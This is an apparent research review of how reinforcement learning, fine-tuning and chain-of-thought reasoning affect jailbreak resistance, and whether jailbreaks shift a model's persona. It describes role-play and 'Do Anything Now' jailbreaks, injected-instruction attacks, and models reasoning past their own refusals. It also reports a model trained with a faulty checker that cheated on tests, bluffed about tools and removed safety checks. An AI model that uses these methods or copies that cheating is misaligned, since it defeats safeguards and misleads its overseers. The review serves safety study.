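Both Think models became more resistant on all five tests. The largest gain was on WildJailbreak, which has 2,000 harmful prompts, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 7B model still answered 98.8% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, up from 98.5%, so the gain did not come from refusing indiscriminately.

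The Instruct model became less resistant to jailbreaks on four of the five tests. It also answered more harmless prompts, 98.0% compared with 96.4% before, so part of the change may be a general shift towards answering. Even after the decline, it was much more resistant than the Think model of the same size.

"Do Anything Now" is a well-known family of jailbreak templates that ask the model to play an assistant without rules. These templates should work less often after reinforcement learning if the training consolidates a single character, and more often if it weakens the assistant persona. They worked less often on the Think models but more often on the Instruct model, so neither prediction holds for reinforcement learning in general.

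The developers' final reinforcement learning run for Think used several verifiers, so its effect may differ from that of rewarding only correct mathematics and code. They later extended the reinforcement learning of the 32B Think model to produce version 3.1, and its resistance to jailbreaks rose from 25.6% to 71.7% on WildJailbreak and from 20.2% to 54.7% on Do Anything Now. This time some of the gain came from extra caution, since the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer reinforcement learning steadily weakens refusals.

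In Latif and colleagues' tests without jailbreaks, reinforcement learning also lowered the Think model's unsafe rate, from 12.2% to 7.6% on SORRY-Bench and from 18.2% to 15.3% on AILuminate. The Instruct model's rate fell from 5.3% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench but rose from 8.9% to 9.8% on AILuminate.

They also found the finished Think model less safe than the finished Instruct model, by 3.7 and 5.6 points. According to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), the developers began the Instruct model's fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, so the gap did not come from turning a chat model into a reasoning model. The unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 8.9% for that Think model and 3.0% for the Instruct model fine-tuned from it. The gap therefore appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before either model's reinforcement learning.

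### Why the examples matter in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest losses of safety in Cho and colleagues' study, but it also gave Olmo 3 most of its refusals. In Latif and colleagues' tests, the supervised fine-tuning stage of Olmo 3 Think cut the base model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 8.9%. The difference probably comes from the content of the training examples. Olmo 3's reasoning data included about 90,000 prompts from three collections that teach a model when not to comply, alongside more than a million examples from a general reasoning set.

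The *Olmo 3* report also gives scores for OpenThinker3, whose developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on reasoning examples in mathematics, code and science. OpenThinker3 resisted 26.7% of HarmBench requests, compared with 80.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. Under Do Anything Now templates, it resisted 1.8%, compared with 59.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. Reinforcement learning on correct answers did not lower resistance this much in any of these comparisons.

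A difference in method may explain part of this. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to copy the tone of the example responses and to always attempt the task, as they do. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from responses it wrote itself, and the divergence penalty, if large enough, discourages changes that do not help it find correct answers. But the comparison is rarely fair, because fine-tuned models often gain much more reasoning ability, as they did in Cho and colleagues' study. No study here compares the two methods after equal gains in reasoning.

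R1 may be weak against jailbreaks mainly because it had learned little about refusing before it was rewarded for correct answers. DeepSeek built R1 by fine-tuning a base model on examples, which may not have taught refusals thoroughly. The single-step studies make this a more plausible main cause than the correctness rewards.

### Rewarding refusals

Cho and colleagues credit the safety of RLVR to its verifiable rewards, but a checker can verify more than correct mathematics. *AlphaAlign* (2025) applies the same kind of reinforcement learning to safety. Its checker detects whether the final answer is a refusal, and the model earns the safety reward if it refuses a prompt labeled harmful or doesn't refuse one labeled harmless. The model has to work out how to reason about safety without examples to imitate.

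In the reweighting formula, this makes success and safety the same thing on harmful prompts, so every safe path gains probability. The theorem applies to those prompts because they are in the training set. The effect on refusals therefore depends more on which behaviour earns the reward, and on which prompts, than on whether a program can verify that behaviour.

Even a reward for safety does not guarantee a safer model. Latif and colleagues used GRPO to reward VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. After training, 15.2% of its responses to new prompts were unsafe, nearly unchanged from 15.4% before. During training, a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, but the researchers removed it for the test. The model may have earned its rewards largely by following that prompt, in which case training would have done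 little to teach it to refuse without one.

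## What thinking before answering does

A chain of thought can help a model detect a jailbreak attempt before it answers, but it can also produce a rationale for complying. Researchers can separate the effect of thinking from that of training by varying how much a model thinks without changing its weights. More thinking made most attacks on OpenAI's o1 models less successful, but turning thinking on made harmful answers somewhat more common in several open-weight models.

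### OpenAI's case for longer thinking

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran o1-preview and o1-mini at different levels of reasoning effort. Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while responding, which here depends mostly on the length of its chain of thought. The researchers did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

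Most of the tests had one clearly correct answer. In some, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In other tests, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page where the researchers had inserted hostile instructions.

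On these tasks, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as thinking time grew. This held for prompts filled with examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted, and for an automated attacker that could revise its approach up to 25 times. More thinking also helped in nearly every test of an attack optimized with access to the model's weights, though strong versions of that attack still often worked. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, success rose with thinking time before falling, probably because a model that barely thinks cannot follow the attacker's pattern either.

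Results on harmful requests were mixed:

- Against 35 known jailbreaks applied to 60 StrongREJECT questions, the goodness@0.1 score rose almost continuously with thinking time.
- The many-example attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on harmful requests, but up to 25% of the time when the requests were about the past. More thinking did not clearly help with the latter.
- The automated attacker needed only a few attempts at every level of thinking.

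Zaremba and colleagues attribute the failures to ambiguity. Many harmful questions ask for information that also has legitimate uses, and the automated attacker often began by removing any sign of bad intent. Answering the reworded question may be within OpenAI's rules, but the grader compared the answer with the original question and counted it as harmful. This is a reasonable defence of the model's judgment, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because the attacker may still get useful information.

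Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts per level, then tried each level's prompts on the other four.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

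The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest thinking level as at the lowest, which is a modest gain. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked less often as thinking time increased, but this drop probably exaggerates the benefit, because the prompts reused at the lowest level had all succeeded against models with more thinking time, while those reused at the highest had all succeeded against models with less.

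At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with reasoning of median length, so a long chain of thought is not a sign of safety in any particular case. Some of the longest chains appeared to be stuck in unproductive loops. Some attacks also target the reasoning itself, so relying on it creates a new weakness.

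Zaremba and colleagues say that longer thinking helps a model apply safety rules to unfamiliar prompts, but only if the rules exist and the model knows them. OpenAI had taught the o1 models its rules through deliberative alignment, so the experiment shows the effect of longer thinking only in models trained this way.

### Longer thinking in open-weight models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including distilled versions of R1. They controlled the length of the chain of thought directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they ended its reasoning and made it answer. If it was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

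Longer thinking helped with two of three kinds of attack when only final answers were scored. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of thinking and about 75% with 16,000. The rate at which it protected a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. In both tests, the prompt told the model what to protect or ignore, and a longer chain of thought gave it more chance to apply that instruction.

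Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of SORRY-Bench requests whatever the limit. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to settle, which is similar to OpenAI's explanation. The two studies therefore agree more about jailbreaks than their titles suggest. Apart from OpenAI's results on known jailbreaks and with human testers, neither study found that longer thinking reliably helps a model refuse.

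When Wu and colleagues scored the chain of thought instead of the answer, the trend reversed and robustness fell as the models reasoned for longer. For a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters, robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% with 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% with 16,000. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20 to 40%.

Their explanation is simple probability. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, whatever came before it, the chance that a chain of L tokens contains at least one harmful token is at least

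1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is 1 in 10,000, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The assumption of a constant minimum risk is doubtful, because once a model has decided to refuse, it may have almost no chance of writing anything harmful. This could be why robustness fell less on harmful requests than on injected instructions.

The practical risk depends on the attack. An injected instruction that appears only in the reasoning may do no damage, but a reader can use harmful instructions wherever they appear, as in DeepSeek's tests of R1 with its reasoning shown. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution. Wu and colleagues point out that some models call outside tools while they reason, so an attack can cause an action before the model gives a final answer.

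### Self-jailbreaking

Reasoning can also lead a model to comply with a harmful request when nobody is trying to trick it. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave nine open-weight reasoning models the 313 forbidden prompts from StrongREJECT without any jailbreak. The models have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and their reasoning training was mostly in mathematics, science and code. GPT-5 rated each final answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), and any score above 1 counted as a successful attack.

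The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60 to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models without reasoning training.

In many of these cases, the chain of thought contained what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, in which a model reasons its way past its own refusal. For example, they asked s1.1-7B, a small model fine-tuned on reasoning examples, for a strategy to steal customers' card details from a shop. The model wrote in its chain of thought that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Nothing in the request supported this, but the model then outlined a strategy. In other chains of thought, models treated a request as fictional, hypothetical or educational, imagined a good outcome, or speculated about legal exceptions.

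The models could still recognize harmful requests, so forgetting what counts as dangerous cannot explain most of their harmful answers. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its chain of thought. When Yong and Bach asked three of the reasoning models to classify the prompts, the models labelled 95 to 99% of the prompts unsafe.

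s1.1 also did not simply copy the excuses from its training data. Yong and Bach did not find typical phrases such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical" in its 1,000 training examples.

Self-jailbreaking is only part of the explanation, since it appeared in 20 to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. If attacks succeeded on 80% of prompts overall, 32 to 64% of all prompts would get a harmful answer without such an excuse in the reasoning. GPT-5 also identified the excuses, and its labels matched human labels well on a sample of 250 chains of thought (93.9% precision and 93.0% recall), so detection errors are unlikely to account for the remainder.

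### Compliance and perceived harm inside the model

Yong and Bach looked for the cause in the internal activity of s1.1-7B. They used a standard technique to represent compliance as a direction, meaning a pattern of activity that grows stronger or weaker as the model becomes more or less compliant. To find it, they gave 100 questions about safety to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model from which s1.1-7B was trained, with system prompts telling it either to help with everything or to refuse everything. The direction is the average activity during helpful responses minus the average during refusals.

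They found a direction for perceived harm in the same way, with system prompts that told the model to classify requests as unsafe or safe. Projecting the model's activity onto a direction gives a score for how strongly the trait is present at that moment.

The directions for compliance and perceived harm are nearly unrelated (their cosine similarity is about 0.1). When Yong and Bach reduced compliance while a model was classifying a harmful request, the model refused to classify it. When they reduced perceived harm, the model classified the request as safe.

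Fine-tuning had made s1.1-7B more willing to comply before it wrote any reasoning, since its compliance score at the end of the prompt was already much higher than its parent's. During the chain of thought, self-jailbreaking sentences then raised compliance further and lowered perceived harm.

To test whether those sentences caused the shift, Yong and Bach stopped the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence in each of 102 hand-labelled cases. They had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone, keeping the earlier reasoning the same. The original sentences raised compliance by 3.1 and lowered perceived harm by 2.9 on average. The replacements had no clear effect on either (−0.2 and +0.1).

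This counterfactual test shows that the excuse affects the model's internal state, but it does not measure the effect on the final answer. A separate experiment did. Without intervention, about 90% of the model's answers after a self-jailbreaking sentence outlined how to carry out the request. When Yong and Bach artificially raised perceived harm just after the sentence, the model refused more often, and stronger adjustments produced more refusals.

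Yong and Bach describe the fine-tuned model as having a more compliant persona. Their evidence is a score on a single direction, which is consistent with that description but also with a general increase in the model's tendency to attempt tasks.

### Fifty safety examples

A small amount of safety data prevented most of the damage to safety. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its parent model, adding 50 examples to the original 1,000. Each new example contains reasoning that recalls a safety policy and applies it to a harmful request. The retrained model's attack success rate on StrongREJECT was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% for the original s1.1-7B, and its mathematics and science scores did not fall. A similar experiment with a Llama model lowered the rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

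The improvement carried over to jailbreaks, though less completely. The rate fell from 85–92% to 14–17% under three kinds of jailbreak, and from 90.7% to 19.7% on WildJailbreak. Using all 1,000 available safety examples gave similar results on WildJailbreak, so Yong and Bach suggest that safety data should also include adversarial prompts.

In about 37% of the retrained model's safe responses, the reasoning still contained a self-jailbreaking attempt, an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway. Its compliance score was also lower than the original model's. The same kind of excuse can therefore lead to a harmful answer or a refusal, depending on how the model was trained.

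### The conflict with Cho and colleagues

Yong and Bach list two of their nine reasoning models as trained only by reinforcement learning: Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B and UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL. Their results chart has no printed values, so the only figure they give for either model is the general range of 60 to 95%. A rise that large from reinforcement learning on correct answers would contradict Cho and colleagues, who found rises of at most 4 percentage points in chat models.

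Neither model is good evidence of such a rise. Yong and Bach compare Nemotron with the Qwen chat model, but Nvidia trained Nemotron from a distilled version of R1, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The difference therefore includes the effect of distillation, which by itself produced very high rates in the other distilled models they tested.

UniReason has a different problem, because Yong and Bach probably compared it with the Qwen3 chat model rather than the model it was trained from. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, made UniReason by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Yong and Bach give its starting point only as "Qwen3" and report a success rate below 5% for it. A base model is unlikely to be that safe. Olmo 3's base model, for example, gave unsafe answers to 39% of the requests in SORRY-Bench. If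 Yong and Bach did use the chat model, UniReason's high rate may mean that it never learned to refuse, rather than that reinforcement learning removed its refusals.

UniReason could still help settle the question because Huan and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on worked solutions to the same mathematics problems. The base model scored 13.0% on AIME 2024, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 55.7%, and the best fine-tuned model scored 52.0%. Measuring how often these three models refuse harmful requests would compare the two training methods after similar gains in reasoning. Huan and colleagues tested general abilities but not refusals, and Yong and Bach tested only the model trained by reinforcement learning.

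The studies agree about supervised fine-tuning, and one fine-tuned model appears in both. For s1.1-32B, Cho and colleagues' figures give a harmfulness rate of 44.1%, up from 9.8% for its parent. Yong and Bach report at least 60%, up from less than 5%. Several differences in the tests could explain why their gap is wider:

- **The judge's threshold.** Yong and Bach count a mostly unhelpful answer as harmful if it contains one significant detail or some vague guidance. HarmBench's classifier, which Cho and colleagues used, ignores vague answers. This could raise the rate for s1.1-32B, but it cannot explain why the parent's rate is lower in Yong and Bach's test.
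- **The prompts.** StrongREJECT's requests are plainly harmful, which makes them easy for a chat model to refuse. Cho and colleagues' prompts are more varied. With the same judge, their rate for s1.1-32B runs from 20.2% on requests for hate speech to 50.3% on I-BeaverTails.
- **Thinking.** Cho and colleagues told every model to think step by step, including the chat models before training. Yong and Bach used each developer's recommended settings, so their chat models probably answered directly. Their comparison would then combine the effect of training with the effect of thinking.
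- **The thinking budget.** Yong and Bach fixed the chain of thought at 500 tokens, which may have cut some models off before they reached a refusal. But Wu and colleagues found that refusals hardly changed between 100 and 16,000 tokens, so this probably matters less.

These differences could easily shift a rate by 10 or 20 points. They are less likely to explain a rise from below 5% to above 60% in the models trained by reinforcement learning, but the choice of comparison models alone makes that result uninformative. Cho and colleagues' pairs remain the better evidence on correctness rewards, although their training runs were small.

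### The same model with thinking on and off

Some models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports this comparison for three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, with a version of Llama-Guard as judge. The table gives the percentage of answers judged harmful.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change, in points |
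|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4 | 41.4 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3 | 35.6 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9 | 41.5 | +10.6 |

Thinking made all three models less safe, and the largest model's safety fell the most. But the effect is small compared with the rise of more than 55 points that Yong and Bach found between chat models and reasoning models. With thinking off, the Qwen3 models still gave harmful answers to about a third of the prompts.

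*The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with established jailbreak methods, which succeeded more often in thinking mode for almost all the models tested. Guiding the model's thinking towards safety cut the attack success rate almost to zero in large and closed models. Thinking therefore need not make a model less safe if something directs it towards the risks of a request.

Results for R1 and related models are less straightforward. *SafeChain* (2025) compares the normal chain of thought with a shortened one, a lengthened one and none. The models were safest with no thinking. Yong and Bach's explanation is that a model that does not reason cannot reason its way to an unsafe answer. Yet lengthening the chain of thought also made the models safer than the default. *SafeChain* suggests that the extra length gives a model time to reconsider an unsafe line of reasoning. If so,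 additional thinking does not always increase the danger.

Even with fixed weights, these comparisons don't perfectly isolate the effect of thinking. A developer may train a hybrid model's two modes on different examples, so turning thinking off can also change which safety training applies. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained R1 to reason before answering, so an empty chain of thought is unusual for it. Claude Sonnet 4, a newer hybrid model, did well in OpenAI's tutor test without reasoning, but that test contains no harmful requests.

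*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) may explain why the results for OpenAI's models differ from those for open-weight ones. It hypothesizes that extra thinking helps more when the parts of an attack resemble what the model saw in training. In its experiments, a chain of thought greatly improved robustness in models that were already fairly robust, and improved it less in weaker ones. Differences in model size did not explain the pattern. If the hypothesis is right, the o1 models, which had extensive safety training, would gain more from thinking than a model fine-tuned only on mathematics.

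Wu and colleagues' results partly challenge this account. Some of the models they tested had additional safety training, yet they report only minor changes in refusals of harmful requests as thinking grew longer. Those models may already have refused so often that they had little room to improve. A stronger test would vary one reasoning model's safety training and thinking time separately, and run the same jailbreaks on every combination.

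## Whether a successful jailbreak is a change of persona

An attack success rate measures how often a model gives forbidden answers. Using it to measure persona range requires assuming that the model gave those answers because it was playing another character, which is plausible for some jailbreaks and doubtful for others. A model may also take on a harmful character without providing harmful content, so two models with the same attack success rate can differ widely in persona range.

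### The argument from role-play

The case that a successful jailbreak changes the model's persona is strongest for role-play jailbreaks, which tell the model to be someone who would comply. Suppose a model refuses a direct request but grants it when told to be a criminal. The request is the same, so the new character seems to have made the difference. If so, the model can still take on the criminal persona, and training that prevented this should make the attack fail.

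Such prompts can greatly increase harmful responses. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) had a language model write prompts that steered GPT-4 towards personalities willing to comply, which raised the share of harmful completions from 0.23% to 42.5%. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used prompts from that research on three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, while the same kinds of question without a persona drew harmful responses 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

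But a role-play prompt may change more than the character. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) sorts jailbreaks into ten patterns, including character role-play, and notes that a single prompt can combine several. When a role-play prompt succeeds, any extra instructions or excuses in it might have worked without the character.

The success rate of a role-play attack therefore depends on three quantities:

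success rate = a × h + (1 − a) × n

Here a is the share of attempts in which the model adopts the persona, and h and n are how often it gives harmful content when it does and does not adopt the persona, respectively. Inferring a change of persona from a change in the jailbreak success rate assumes that a changed, but a change in h or n would also change the rate.

### How many jailbreaks use a persona

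Many jailbreaks do not ask the model to adopt a different persona. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) divides jailbreak techniques into seven families, and only one covers impersonation and fictional scenarios, although role-play is among the most used techniques. Some prompts present a harmful question as historical research, which an ordinary assistant might answer without changing persona. Others get the model to begin its response helpfully. Marks and colleagues suggest that many jailbreaks work this way, because a response that begins helpfully tends to continue helpfully.

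Researchers at OpenAI found that persona jailbreaks also look different inside a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that became more active after the fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

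The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o respond like a comically evil character, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less malicious.

Wang and colleagues measured this feature's activity on 15,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet and 15,000 ordinary instructions. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to identify which prompts described in detail an "atypical and transgressive" persona. The feature's peak activity separated these persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93.

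The feature's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.93 means that it is more active on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. A detector that guessed at random would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1.

The result is good evidence that jailbreaks are not all alike internally. It does not show how common persona jailbreaks are, because AUROC does not depend on the proportions of the two groups. It also does not show that the model adopted the persona, because the test classified prompts whether or not they worked. The feature might partly respond to the offensive language people use to describe such characters.

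If persona jailbreaks are a distinct kind of attack, a success rate pooled over all kinds can hide the rate that matters for persona range. Suppose half of a test's prompts are persona jailbreaks. Against one model, 60% of these succeed and 20% of the other prompts do. Against a second model, 20% of the persona jailbreaks succeed and 60% of the others do. Both models have a pooled rate of 40%. If four fifths of the prompts were persona jailbreaks, the pooled rates would be 52% and 28%, with no change in either model.

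Krishna and colleagues' results for R1 and V3 show that this can happen. The two models were nearly tied on role-play prompts but far apart on the tree of attacks. DeepSeek's pooled rate for R1 would hide any such difference.

### What reward did to the default character

In the same OpenAI paper, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, and a "helpful-only" version of it made without safety data, on coding tasks or on requests for health, legal or car-repair advice. A grader model rewarded accurate responses in some runs and inaccurate ones in others. The researchers then asked the models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

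Rewarding inaccurate responses made the models malicious on these questions in many of the domains. The effect was stronger in the helpful-only models. A reward is a number and contains no villainous text to copy, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training drew on a representation of bad characters that the model already had.

The chains of thought provide some support for the persona explanation. The original o3-mini's reasoning often refers to its role as ChatGPT. Models rewarded for inaccurate responses sometimes referred to another character instead, such as a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" or the character from the Do Anything Now jailbreak. Models rewarded for accurate responses mentioned such characters much less often.

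This looks like a change in which character the model plays by default. None of the test questions asked the model to play anyone, so the results are not evidence that it can play more characters than before. If it could already play the "bad boy" when prompted, reward may have made that character more likely without adding a new one. The change was also incomplete, since only some chains of thought mention another persona.

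The old character may also remain easy to recover. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on insecure code, which made it malicious, and then on secure code. After 35 steps on secure code, only 0.1% of its responses were malicious. Fine-tuning the malicious model on correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%. But both methods involved further training, and the model had not gone through their reinforcement learning, so the results do not show whether a prompt alone could bring the Assistant back after that reinforcement learning.

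The runs that rewarded accurate responses are closer to how DeepSeek trained R1, and they showed no sign that a malicious persona had replaced the assistant persona. In another experiment, however, a faulty checker did not detect cheating on programming tests, so a model from the o3-mini family learned to cheat in about 80% of attempts. It gave no malicious responses to the 44 questions, but it was more likely than an honestly trained copy to bluff about tools it did not have and to remove safety checks. Reinforcement learning can therefore worsen a model's behaviour without producing the malicious persona that the main test was designed to detect.

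### The Assistant Axis

The toxic persona feature responds to one kind of character, but Lu and colleagues wanted to map many characters and locate the default Assistant among them. They wrote prompts for 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and had three chat models answer 240 questions in each role. A judge model labelled each response as full role-play, partial role-play or none. For each role a model adopted, they averaged the model's internal activity over its responses.

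In all three models, the main difference between roles was how much they resembled the Assistant. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the model's average activity when it answers as itself minus its average activity across the roles it fully adopted. Projecting a response onto this axis shows how close the model is to its default character. The axis also exists in base models, where strengthening it makes them write more from the viewpoint of helpful people such as therapists and consultants.

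A model can move away from the Assistant without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models drifted when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness, but stayed close to the Assistant when users wanted help with code or writing. Reinforcement learning on programming problems may therefore mostly reward responses that a model already gives as the Assistant, which would fit the idea that reinforcement learning consolidates a single character. However, Lu and colleagues did not train any models, and of the three they studied, only Qwen 3 had reasoning training, and they turned off its thinking mode.

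The researchers tested whether distance from the Assistant leads to harmful answers by giving a model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then asking it a harmful question in the next turn. The further the model had moved from the Assistant in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

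Much of the rest presumably depends on which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. If reinforcement learning stopped the model from playing angels but not demons, its range of personas would shrink while the success rate of demon jailbreaks stayed the same.

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the movement with a method they call activation capping. If h is the model's activity at some layer, v is the Assistant Axis and τ is a threshold, the method replaces h with

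h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

When the projection h·v is at or above the threshold, the minimum is zero, so nothing changes. When it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to the threshold. In Qwen and Llama, applying the cap at several layers cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general ability. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary.

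This is the best evidence here that leaving the Assistant persona causes some jailbreaks to succeed. But roughly 40% or more of the harmful responses remained, even though all the prompts relied on personas. Either the model can give harmful answers while still close to the Assistant persona, or a single axis doesn't fully capture a change of persona.

One conversation shows especially clearly that adopting a persona and giving harmful information are separate parts of a persona jailbreak. A user told Qwen to be an information broker who arranges insider trading. Without capping, the model took the role and gave unethical information. With capping, it still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. A judge looking only for forbidden content would have recorded a failed attack, but it would have been wrong to infer from that failure that the model's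 range of personas had narrowed.

In the uncapped conversation, Qwen's activity returned to the Assistant's normal range after several ordinary requests for explanations, and the model then refused a request for help getting a fake passport in half of the runs. A single harmful response can show that a model adopted a character briefly, but not that it can sustain one, which persona range also requires. *Blind Compliance* (2026) criticizes research on persona jailbreaks for mostly scoring single responses and treating the character as a means to an end.

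### Other reasons for a high success rate

A model that is more vulnerable to jailbreaks may be a more compliant version of the same assistant. Yong and Bach's compliance direction fits this explanation, and so does a later experiment by Zhong and Li (2026) in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. Zhong and Li derived a "compliant persona" direction from contrasting system prompts and strengthened it in two small chat models. This lowered the refusal rate on StrongREJECT's prompts from 97.4% to 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

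In both models, this direction is almost unrelated to the Assistant Axis (cosine similarity 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen). A model can apparently become far more compliant without moving away from the default Assistant. Zhong and Li call the result a persona, but eagerness to comply could also be one trait of the usual character.

They argue that this persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal, because removing the direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had also added the direction at layer 20, so removing it there largely cancelled their own intervention. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and that restored the rate to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there had no effect.

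Their results also show why fewer refusals need not mean more harmful answers. When they strengthened the compliant direction, 42.2% of Llama's responses complied and 56.2% were incoherent or only partly revealed harmful information. StrongREJECT's own classifier gave an attack success rate of 7.0%.

A second possibility is a weaker tendency to refuse. *HARC* (2026) finds that the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and suggests that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Consistent with this, many of the reasoning models Yong and Bach studied labelled requests unsafe and then answered them.

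In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found a similar split among models that had lost their refusals through different changes to their weights. All complied with nearly every harmful request. But the models trained by reinforcement learning to comply still judged the requests harmful, and their internal activity stayed closest to the original model's. The fine-tuned models had changed much more. Reinforcement learning can evidently redirect a model's behaviour while leaving most of the model as it was. The character may still have changed somewhat, because scores on questionnaires about dark personality traits shifted more than scores on ordinary personality tests. The reinforcement learning in this study rewarded harmful compliance, so the results do not show the effect of rewarding correct mathematics.

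Third, the model may have become better at answering questions, which can raise its StrongREJECT score without any change in its character or willingness to comply.

### Other reasons for a low success rate

External filters, such as DeepSeek's, are the simplest example because they don't change the model. R1 could play the same characters with or without the filter, but users would see fewer of them with it.

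Training can produce a similar effect inside a model. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that it adds something like a content filter on every character's words. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document about making a biological weapon, and the model always changed the subject, even without the format of a conversation with the Assistant. This suggests that a model could keep a wide range of characters that all avoid certain topics.

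*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that strengthening refusal can leave a role-play persona in place. In non-transformer models, role-play attacks still succeeded 38.0% of the time when the researchers strengthened only refusal, and 17.5% when they also suppressed the persona. In the two transformers they examined, the persona and refusal directions were aligned instead of opposed, so this result may not carry over to models like R1 and GPT-4o.

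### The same success rate with different ranges

An invented example shows how much an attack success rate can leave out. Four models each receive 100 harmful requests presented as role-play and 100 requests to play a harmless character, such as a lighthouse keeper or a grumpy chess coach, for a whole conversation. The table gives the attack success rate against each model and the number of harmless characters it sustains.

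| | Plays harmless characters well | Plays them badly |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses most harmful requests | Careful actor: 10%, 80 characters | Rigid assistant: 10%, 20 characters |
| Grants most harmful requests | Unguarded actor: 60%, 80 characters | Pliable assistant: 60%, 20 characters |

The careful actor takes the harmful role in 80 of the 100 attempts but gives forbidden content in only 10 of them, so in the formula above a is 0.8 and h is 0.125. The rigid assistant takes the role in only 20 attempts and gives forbidden content in 10 of them, so a is 0.2 and h is 0.5. Neither gives harmful content out of character, so n is zero. Both therefore have a success rate of 10%, although the careful actor sustains four times as many harmless characters.

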